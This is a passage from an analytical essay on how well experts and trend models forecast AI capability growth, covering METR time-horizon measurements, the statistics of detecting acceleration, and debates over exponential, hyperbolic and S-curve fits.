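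This is weaker support for trend lines in AI than it seems. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. For MATH in 2021, assuming no change would have been even less accurate than the actual forecast, and there were too few past results to draw a trend. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, close to the rise on MATH. But that is only one example, and the reader wanted someone to collect data from many benchmarks.

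On AI questions alone, the domain experts' 2022 forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. That gap has since closed or reversed. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected longer time horizons and slightly earlier general AI than the experts did, while the public expected slower progress in time horizons than either group.

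How people make their forecasts also seems to matter. In 2022 Steinhardt believed, largely from informal conversations, that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later he ranked the tournament's AI experts above both groups of generalists. He suggested that experts who register forecasts may be better informed than most, and that people think harder when they have to write down a number with some money at stake.

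AI Digest's respondents who expected general AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why underestimates are easier to find

Before its deadline, a forecast can be proved too low but not too high. The panel's forecast of 14% for 2026 was already too low when GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A forecast of 60% might be just as wrong, but nobody could know that until the end of 2026. A list of failed forecasts compiled before the deadlines will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if forecasters err equally in both directions.

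Record scores also can't fall, so when the best score on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could turn out at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. Developers of new benchmarks usually aim for problems that current models can't solve, so many benchmark forecasts start with this imbalance.

Broad forecasting questions often take years to resolve, or never resolve. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to resolve in 2030. AI Digest's respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from persuasive AI to "high" during 2025, but OpenAI removed the category from its framework that April.

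People may disagree about what a result means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years and Tyler Cowen one to two. The institute claimed parity in July 2026, which would make even Cowen's forecast look slow. But Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes the measure, because on questions taken from prediction markets, no AI or human entrants reliably beat the market price they had been given.

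Memory also distorts the record. Cotra, who came third among AI Digest's 421 respondents, made a new set of predictions in January 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she says her time-horizon forecast already looked too low by early March. She also thought AI had refuted her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found the case more ambiguous when she checked.

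Successful predictions attract attention too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the accuracy of a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, then lists exceptions in both directions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

Bold predictions that failed are easier to forget. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the post rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that an AI would match him at proving theorems. Both predictions were false.

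The fairest test is to score every answer to a set of questions that close on the same date. AI Digest's five benchmark questions nearly meet this standard, and the median forecast was nearly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. But the respondents were volunteers, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so their accuracy does not show that AI experts' forecasts in general had caught up with progress. The only benchmark forecast from the institute's panel that has already proved wrong, made late that same year, was too low.

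## Does a surprised expert mean that the trend model failed?

An expert is surprised when something they thought unlikely happens. A trend model fails when outcomes fall outside its predicted range more often or further than its stated uncertainty permits. Either can happen without the other, because the expert's expectations may differ from the model's predictions.

| | Outcome close to the trend | Outcome far from the trend |
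|---|---|---|
| Experts surprised | In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel badly underestimated scores on a hard programming benchmark, while the ECI kept rising by about 15 points a year | In early 2026 time horizons ran ahead of both the old seven-month doubling and the forecasts of a METR employee |
| Experts not surprised | Training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, and the compute predictions in *AI 2027* were mostly on schedule | In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had more than twice the time horizon that a seven-month doubling implied, but METR had already suggested that growth might be faster |

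The top-left case is imperfect because the experts forecast one measure and the trend describes another. The largest miss, the 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark, cannot be placed in the table because there were too few earlier results to draw a trend that could have failed.

The cases on the right are misses, but a miss alone does not show that the trend model failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by the METR employee, describes the top-right case. When the author made forecasts for 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". That February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The author had good reason to revise the forecasts, but the old trend gave between 6 and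 7 hours for the same month, which was within the interval, so the measurement had not ruled it out.

### How steady growth surprises people

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series that grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, every year and asked for its value in the tenth year. The right answer was e^10, or about 22,000, and 90% of the subjects gave less than half of that. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes a simple rule that reproduces such answers. If the true series is e^(bx), people continue it roughly as e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. They correctly assume that the growth rate is constant, but they typically put it at less than a fifth of its true value.

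Someone with a β of 0.2 uses only a fifth of the growth rate, so they would expect a time horizon that doubles every seven months to double every 35. Starting from 60 minutes, they would forecast about 72 minutes nine months later, while steady growth would bring it to 146. The outcome would be about twice their forecast even though the trend had not changed.

People made the same kind of mistake about real events. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose almost linearly and were too high on the first three days and too low on the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Someone who expects linear growth can therefore look too pessimistic about an epidemic, or too optimistic about a technology,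 until the actual numbers exceed their estimates.

How well people extrapolate exponential growth depends heavily on how the data are presented. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves. They underestimated most when the chart had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced, and their forecasts were more accurate with logarithmic charts. Timmers and Wagenaar had found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people also do much better with falling series, although even then only about a quarter of those who saw numbers extrapolated correctly. By that logic, "the compute needed halves every eight months" should mislead fewer people than the same trend expressed as growing efficiency.

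People seem to be even worse at judging a change in the growth rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* asked subjects for the number of cases under fast growth, the number under slow growth, and the number avoided by slowing the disease. The third answer should equal the first minus the second, but in two versions of the question, 66% and 76% of subjects gave a smaller number than their own first two answers implied. If this carries over to technology, many people would underestimate the effect of a shorter doubling time, even if they had heard about the change.

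The bias also affects decisions about money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency to intuitively treat exponential functions as linear. They found that more biased households borrowed more, saved less and benefited more from financial advice.

None of these subjects were AI researchers, who regularly look at logarithmic charts. The bias also doesn't explain one of the expert misses. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which is in line with a doubling every seven months. The experts therefore compounded correctly but used a growth rate that was probably outdated.

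The same panel's longer forecast, however, was eight hours by 2030. That leaves only 1.2 doublings for the three or four years after 2026, or one every 29 to 39 months. This is between a fifth and a quarter of the seven-month pace, close to what the laboratory rule would predict. The forecast may reflect that rule, or the experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on spending. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the numbers alone.

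### How a trend can break without surprising anyone

A trend model can also fail without surprising someone who expected the change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, notes that METR's first report on time horizons, in March 2025, described a possible speed-up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. This was speculative, since it rested on only six data points. But starting from the 60 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, those doubling times give a range of 209 to 480 minutes nine months later. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. A reader who had taken the possible speed-up seriously would not have been surprised that the seven-month trend missed. Claude Opus 4.5 did surprise others, including the Redwood Research author who found it well above expectations.

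The fast trend could also break without surprising the forum poster, who expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

### What a trend model must state

A line on a logarithmic chart is a weak basis for judging whether a trend model failed, because the next point will almost never fall exactly on it. To be testable, the model also needs an expected range of scatter around the line, and that range has to be wider for dates further in the future.

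Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show how to derive such a spread. They contrast two ways of adding noise to an exponential. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost and μ its average yearly change. A regression line treats each year's noise as temporary:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

A good year puts the technology below the line, and the next year it is expected back on it. In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

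y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here a lucky breakthrough is permanent, and later progress builds on it. Forecasts therefore start from the latest observation instead of from a line through the whole history. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and if the yearly shocks have standard deviation K, their contribution to the squared error is K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from a limited record. With m past yearly changes, the squared error of that estimate is K²/m, and because an error in the slope grows in proportion to distance, it contributes K²τ²/m after τ years. Together,

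expected squared error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, the bracket is 1.2 one year ahead, 10 five years ahead and 30 ten years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error after ten years is five times as large as after one. (Because the forecaster has to estimate K too, Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by a further (m−1)/(m−3), which doubles it when m is 5.)

### The test on 53 technologies

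Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using it to make forecasts from past dates. They had cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, PVC and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each technology and year, they estimated μ and K from the previous five changes and forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead. That gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

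The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it allows. The reason, they argue, is that good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. They added a parameter θ, which carries part of each year's shock into the next:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

The forecast errors fit the model when θ is 0.63, but the test very strongly rejected the plain random walk, where θ is zero. However, Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match those same errors, and a separate estimate from the cost records gave only 0.25. The plain random walk fails regardless of that choice. Its curve was about right, but the typical error was roughly 40% larger than the model predicted.

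Several of the test's records contain lasting changes of trend. The forecasts covered those periods too, so the errors already include the effect of the changes, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict, with K rising by about 0.76 for each unit increase in the absolute value of μ. A forecast spread that suits PVC would therefore be far too narrow for an AI trend that doubles several times a year.

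However, Farmer and Lafond selected technologies based on their improvement over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. This excluded nuclear power, whose cost rose. They also cite nuclear power as a reason not to rely on experts alone, because forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Experts can be surprised in the same direction for that long only if they don't learn from the trend.

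Adding a second trend model doesn't provide an independent check either. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so when two trend models miss together, a single shock may have caused both errors.

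### Claude Opus 4.5 against the seven-month trend

We can now take the time horizon as a worked example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. Nine months later, at one doubling every seven months, the forecast is

60 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The measurement is about 2.2 times 146 minutes, a gap of 1.1 doublings. A four-month doubling time gives 60 × 2^(9/4), or about 285 minutes, which is 0.2 doublings too low.

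The four-month trend clearly did better on this model, but the doubling time alone isn't enough to tell whether the seven-month trend failed.

The missing spread matters most. Farmer and Lafond's results give a very rough idea of what it might be. A seven-month doubling is a growth rate of 1.19 a year, for which their relation between speed and noise gives a K of about 0.92. With six years of data and a forecast nine months ahead, the typical error is

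0.92 × √(0.75 + 0.75²/6) ≈ 0.85

or 1.2 doublings. On that basis, a miss of 1.1 doublings is ordinary. Transistors were steadier, with a K about half their growth rate, and the same ratio would make the typical error about 0.76 doublings and the miss 1.5 times that. Neither calculation is a real test, because time horizons are not costs and grow faster than any of the 53 technologies. But a forecaster who had called 1.1 doublings in nine months impossible would have needed evidence that time horizons are much more regular than transistor prices.

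METR also changed its test tasks, but the effect was too small to explain the miss. Both measurements come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks than the one that gave the seven-month doubling time. METR cautions that growth rates on the two sets are not directly comparable over the whole period. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days after the change, though a straight line fitted slightly less well. A doubling time of 196 days is closer to six and a half months, and would make the forecast for Opus 4.5 about 158 minutes. On the old tasks, METR had put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, so changing the tasks accounts for about 0.15 doublings of its measured level.

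Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting made more difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. A 20% reduction would cut Opus 4.5's horizon to 256 minutes and the forecast's miss to 0.8 doublings. If the interval moved by the same percentage, its lower end would fall from 170 to 136 minutes, below the forecast of 146. The starting value of 60 minutes is also uncertain, but the errors in the two estimates partly cancel because both models attempted the same tasks.

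Finally, one model can't show how often a trend misses. Opus 4.5 is a good example because it was far above the trend line, but choosing examples for that reason guarantees a large miss. To call the seven-month trend a failure, we would want its forecasts for every record-setting model after March 2025, measured on one set of tasks, and a count of how many models fell outside the stated range. There was little time to collect these data because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged set of tasks by then.

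### A forecast from September 2024

The paper that introduced the method behind the ECI contains a second backtest. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of frontier models up to the start of September 2024, extended it over the following year, and compared it with the actual scores. The line was slightly too low. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, so the forecast had missed a new training method as well as a few higher scores.

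Whether a miss seems slight depends partly on the unit. A forecaster who used only the slow slope from before April 2024, 0.352 a year on the paper's scale, would have been about 0.34 too low after a year in which scores rose by 0.689. That shortfall is a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 1.8 doublings of the time horizon by the paper's conversion. The real backtest presumably missed by less, because its trend line also included the faster months from April to August.

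Epoch AI chose a cutoff just as reasoning models arrived, which made the test as hard as possible. The small miss is therefore somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on straight-line forecasts, but it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. To measure that, someone has to repeat the forecast from every possible date, as Farmer and Lafond did, and compare the errors with a spread fixed beforehand.

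### Can a wide enough model ever fail?

One objection is that this makes trend models too hard to disprove. If the allowed range widens the further ahead a forecast looks, and widens again after every surprise, a defender of steady growth can always say that the latest result fell within it.

Ranges that are too wide are also an error, and one that can be measured. A model's 80% ranges should miss about one outcome in five. If a hundred independent outcomes all fall inside them, the model is miscalibrated, just as clearly as if half had fallen outside.

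Even a single outcome can count against a forecast that is too wide, because such a forecast gives little probability to any particular result. Suppose three forecasters predict Opus 4.5's result from the seven-month trend, each using a normal distribution in doublings but with a different standard deviation. The probability they give to a range a tenth of a doubling wide around the measured 320 minutes is 0.6% with a standard deviation of half a doubling, 2.1% with one doubling, and 0.8% with five. The widest forecast scores almost as badly as the one that was too narrow, though it can hardly be called wrong.

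A forecaster also cannot widen the forecast range after seeing the result. Farmer and Lafond's plain random walk allowed for accumulating shocks and an uncertain slope, but it still failed their test. They could detect the failure because they had fixed the model's spread from earlier data and then checked thousands of forecasts.

The objection is strongest when the data cover only a short period, as they do in AI. The rough calculation from cost data puts the typical error for Opus 4.5 at 1.2 doublings, so a range of two such errors either way runs from 27 minutes to 13 hours. The range even includes values below 60 minutes, which are impossible for a record because an earlier model had already reached 60 minutes. The seven-month and four-month trends both fit within this range. Almost any result would be consistent with a steady-growth model this loose, so that consistency would be no evidence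 that growth was steady.

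## How much data does it take to tell steady growth from accelerating growth?

A few years of model releases are enough to measure how fast capabilities grow, but usually not enough to show whether that growth is speeding up. A regression with one extra term shows why, and how much more data would be needed.

### Measuring the bend

Let y be the quantity of interest, such as the time horizon, and t the time in years. Under steady growth, log y follows a straight line, a + bt. To allow for acceleration, we add a squared term:

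log y = a + bt + ct²

This is the log-quadratic curve from the first section. If the logarithm is to base 2, the growth rate is b + 2ct doublings per year, and this rate rises by 2c every year.

Real models scatter around any such curve. Suppose that n models are spread evenly over T years, and that each misses the curve by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The standard error of a regression coefficient is σ/√(nV), where V is the variance of whatever part of its variable the other terms can't reproduce. For the slope of a straight line, V is the variance of the release dates, T²/12. For c, it helps to measure t from the middle of the period. Early and late dates are then mirror images, so the term bt can't imitate t² at all, and V is the variance of t² itself, T⁴/80 − T⁴/144 = T⁴/180. This gives

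standard error of the slope in a straight-line fit ≈ σ√(12/n) / T

standard error of c ≈ σ√(180/n) / T²

If growth sped up from 2 doublings a year to 4 over three years, 2c would be 2/3, or 0.67, and c would be 0.33. With 16 models released over that period and a scatter of half a doubling, the standard error of c would be 0.5 × √(180/16) / 9, or about 0.19. Even if the estimate were exactly right, its 95% interval would run from −0.07 to 0.74, which includes zero, the value for steady growth. A study of this size would detect the speed-up at the usual 5% level only about four times in ten.

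A straight line fitted to the same 16 models would estimate average growth precisely, at about 3 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.14. The bend is harder to detect because it is small compared with the scatter. The true curve is half a doubling above the best straight line at both ends and a quarter of a doubling below it in the middle.

Half a doubling is a fair guess for the measurement error in time horizons. In a January note, METR (2026) described its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. The error is larger for newer models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval in that note runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. METR says comparisons between models are a bit more precise, because their performance is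 correlated. But some models really are better or worse than the trend, which adds to the scatter.

The large error on the newest model matters because models at the ends of the period influence c the most. In the example, overestimating the last of the 16 models by 0.9 doublings would raise c by about 0.16, nearly half its true value.

For an 80% chance of detecting the speed-up, we would need either about 40 models in the same three years or about eight more months of releases at the old rate. Waiting helps so much because the bend has more time to grow. With twice the span at the same release rate, or 32 models over six years, the standard error of c would fall by a factor of 4√2, or 5.7, to 0.03. This assumes that the growth rate keeps rising in the same way. If it rose once and then stayed constant, a squared term would be the wrong description, and we would have to look for a break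 at an unknown date.

### Shocks that last

The calculation so far treats each model's deviation as independent. In the random walk with drift from the previous section, a lucky breakthrough also lifts every later model. Let K be the standard deviation of one year's shocks, in doublings.

Each gap between two releases now gives its own noisy estimate of the growth rate. For a gap of d years, that estimate has an error of K/√d, and the whole period contains T/d such gaps. Since 2c is the slope of a straight line through these estimates, the formula for the error of a slope gives (K/√d) × √(12d/T) / T. The d cancels, and halving the result gives

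standard error of c ≈ K√3 / T^1.5

The result no longer depends on the number of models. If each breakthrough affects every later model, testing twice as many models in the same three years mostly measures the same breakthroughs twice.

| Kind of noise | 16 models in 3 years | 32 models in 3 years | 32 models in 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, σ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Lasting, K = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
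| Lasting, K = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

With lasting shocks, doubling the span reduces the error by a factor of 2.8 instead of 5.7. Our rough estimate of K from technology costs was equivalent to 1.3 doublings. With that K, the standard error after three years would be 0.44, which is larger than the c we are trying to detect. Actual series contain both kinds of noise, and a short series provides little information about how much of each is present.

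### Scoring rival curves

A quadratic is only one of many curves that bend upwards. To compare curves with different numbers of parameters, statisticians often use the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = n ln(MSE) + 2k

BIC = n ln(MSE) + k ln n

Here MSE is the mean squared error of the fit and k is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. With 16 models, the extra parameter of a quadratic adds 2 points to AIC and 2.8 to BIC, so the quadratic has to reduce the mean squared error by 12% under AIC or 16% under BIC to offset this penalty.

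In the worked example, the quadratic would typically beat the straight line by about 2.5 points on AIC and 1.7 on BIC. Both criteria would pick the right curve, but if the two curves were considered equally likely beforehand, a BIC gap of 1.7 corresponds to odds of only a little over 2 to 1 in favor of the quadratic.

Climate research shows what a decisive result looks like. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) compares trends in 672 months of temperatures, from 1970 to 2025, with adjustments for El Niño and solar activity. On one of its datasets, HadCRUT, the quadratic beats the straight line by 45 BIC points, although it makes the typical error only 4% smaller. With 16 data points, so small an improvement would have counted against the quadratic on both criteria. (Neighboring months tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than 672 independent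 observations would provide.)

Researchers needed 56 years of monthly temperature data to establish a bend this firmly, and those data are still much less informative about its shape. The quadratic outscores the log-augmented line, whose growth rises ever more slowly, by only 8 points.

AIC and BIC are calculated from the same data used to fit the curve. Out-of-sample error, measured on observations left out of the fit, is a stricter test. If those observations come from the middle of the series, the test shows only how well the curve fills gaps, so an analyst who wants to test forecasts has to leave out the latest observations, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves.

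Such forecasts can reveal acceleration fairly quickly when noise is independent. In our example, a model released one year after the other 16 would be about 1.8 doublings above the extended straight line, nearly three times the typical forecast error of 0.6. If the shocks last and K is 1, the best steady-growth forecast starts from the latest model. That forecast would be about 1.3 doublings too low, which is not unusual given its typical error of 1.2.

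### Close fits, distant forecasts

The squared term has little effect within the range of the data, but its effect grows quickly beyond it. In the example, changing c by one standard error moves the fitted curve by 0.3 doublings at the end of the data, by 1 doubling a year after that point, and by 7.7 doublings (a factor of about 200) five years after it.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who blogs as titotal, fits two curves to METR's time horizons. Both curves have three parameters and bend upwards, and they fit the data almost equally well. Yet in 2030 one reaches a time horizon of a few months, while the other has already reached infinity.

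*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, makes the same point with a more thorough model. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions, giving each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It then fits four curves to ability over time. In the straight-line fit, the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months.

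The post scores each curve by how much probability it gives to observations left out of the fit. The four scores differ by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, and the post treats them as tied. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person a month and on tasks that take 125 years. The AI Futures Project has used 125 years as a threshold for fully automated coding.

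| Curve | Parameters | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
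| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes its curve is correct, so the disagreement between rows is uncertainty that the intervals leave out. The intervals are also too narrow because the post treats the human times as exact. A statistician who works with METR recalled that only about 60% of its estimated task times were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, the horizons of all recent models shift together, and testing more models won't correct the error.

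The post also fits a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Its Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for that date, which the data barely changed. The post says "your priors rule here" about the choice between curves, meaning that the choice depends mainly on what one believed before seeing the data.

A METR researcher replied that the post had used only recent models, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best over the full record since 2019. When the author added the older models, the scores of the four curves differed by at most about three points. The formula for c implies that the longer span should have made the curves much easier to tell apart, but it holds only if one curve describes the whole period, and the full series has a visible kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve fits well.

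### The hyperbola that reached infinity in 2025

Comparisons can also go wrong when rival curves are fitted by different rules. In 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, a forum post claimed that a hyperbola fit the time horizons much better than an exponential. The horizon would become infinite in November 2025, May 2026 or November 2026, depending on how sharply the hyperbola rose.

The author had fitted the hyperbola by minimizing squared errors in hours, but the exponential by minimizing squared errors in the logarithm of hours. A fit to the logarithm gives a 10% miss the same weight whether a model's horizon is ten seconds or two hours, while a fit in hours depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons. The author then compared both curves in hours, which was bound to make the exponential look bad.

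A reader found the mistake and repeated the comparison. In the original fits, one of the hyperbolas had a total squared error of 0.21 and the exponential had 1.29. When the reader refitted the exponential in hours, its error fell to 0.11, half that of the hyperbola. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to the logarithm. The author accepted the correction. All three dates have now passed without an infinite time horizon, which rules out those hyperbolas but not one with a later date.

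### The S-curve that levelled off too early

Ge and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a curve that implies slowing growth. They fitted an S-curve, whose inflection point is in the past, to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted the S-curve directly to the horizons, while METR fitted the exponential to their logarithm. The S-curve also has three parameters to the exponential's two, and they tested neither curve on models left out of the fit.

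Their inflection point, 6 June 2025, is when the S-curve rises fastest on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve that starts from zero has no inflection point, because it bends downwards from the beginning. Its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its initial value by the date they give.

Later results contradict this curve, which levels off at exactly twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling can hardly be much above six hours. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice that, though its wide interval made it uncertain. By May 2026, the best models had exceeded METR's 16-hour limit.

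Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two parts. One S-curve describes the base model and another describes what reasoning adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

A series of S-curves can look like steady exponential growth if one technology takes over just as another levels off. The model has six parameters for the trend, two for each of the two S-curves plus the two multipliers. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, the horizon would then level off.

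This projection stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattened. Both were too low even before they diverged. A seven-month doubling time, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, gives about five hours in July 2026, a level Opus 4.6 had probably passed in February. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues still found exponential gains in November. This is evidence against a plateau, but not yet strong evidence, because less than five months had passed since July. At one doubling every four months, steady growth and a complete standstill would be only 1.2 doublings apart by November.

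A later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its stated goal is still only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the S-curves support that claim. Before July 2026, someone who had seen only the 15 models could not have ruled out a plateau from the fit.

### Adding up S-curves

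Ge and colleagues multiply S-curves. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add them up, one for each historical wave of AI:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave, aᵢ is the ceiling, mᵢ is the midpoint and wᵢ sets how gradually the wave unfolds. They fitted three waves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this fit, the current wave has its midpoint in 2024, and they expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

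The sum of S-curves scored 169 on AIC, far better than a single S-curve (371) or an exponential (444). But the log-periodic power law, which some physicists use to model stock-market bubbles, scored only a third of a point worse. That curve breaks down at a finite critical date, so AIC barely separated the best-scoring curve from one with the kind of date that Jin and colleagues wanted to rule out.

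The data also end before the midpoint of the third wave, at only about 42% of its fitted ceiling. As titotal explains, until an S-curve has clearly passed its inflection point, the data can hardly show where it will level off. When titotal fitted an S-curve to scores on the benchmark RE-Bench, the fitted curve put the scores already close to their maximum, which titotal did not believe.

A bigger problem is that Jin and colleagues counted notable systems and, in a second dataset, papers. These counts measure how active the field is. Companies could release fewer models each year while each one improved on the last by more than before. Cumulative totals also look smoother than yearly figures because each total includes all the earlier ones, so a close fit to them is weaker evidence than it seems.

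### Must time horizons become superexponential?

Since the data don't settle whether growth is steady or accelerating, forecasters rely on arguments about which to expect. The most influential is Kokotajlo's argument that the growth of time horizons has to speed up. Suppose AIs can reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, but not tasks that take 160 years. He finds it implausible that getting from one to the other would take as long as four doublings at the usual pace. An AI that can manage a ten-year project has presumably learned most of what a longer one requires.

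He also argues that some skills, such as noticing after a week that a plan isn't working, matter only for tasks above a certain length. Going from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a day may require many new skills, but going from one year to 24 years probably requires few. So if AIs acquire skills at a constant rate, later doublings will take less time.

In the simplest version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next take 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. The total is a geometric series:

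4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon reaches infinity at T₀/α. With t in months, the curve for this example is

horizon = starting horizon / (1 − t/40)^6.6

so shrinking doublings by a fixed percentage gives hyperbolic growth.

| Months since the start | Doublings, at a steady 4 months each | Doublings, if each takes 10% less time |
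|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 36 | 9 | 21.9 |
| 40 | 10 | Infinitely many |

After a year the two curves are only 0.4 doublings apart, less than the scatter we assumed for a single model.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to this curve, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. titotal's best-known objection is that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Even if the model started with AIs that manage one-nanosecond tasks and required trillion-year tasks, it would still produce superhuman coders before the end of 2029. titotal also objected that the modelers had fixed the 10% without explaining it or allowing for uncertainty, although few other inputs affected the result as much. A graph published with the scenario gave the figure as 15%.

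AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) replies that the nanosecond example wrongly changes the starting horizon without changing the starting doubling time. The ease of the next doubling should depend on how capable AIs already are, so a model that starts at a much shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve to a later date. This is reasonable, but it means that forecasters have to estimate matching values for the current horizon and the current doubling time from the data, and the doubling time is uncertain.

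The two sides also disagree about what an infinite horizon means. titotal takes it to mean success at tasks that would take a human infinite time, which makes little sense. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean that an AI does at least as well as skilled people at tasks of every length. It gives the example of a human programmer sped up a hundredfold, who could make a hundred attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of working and the programmer could recognize success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time, however long the task.

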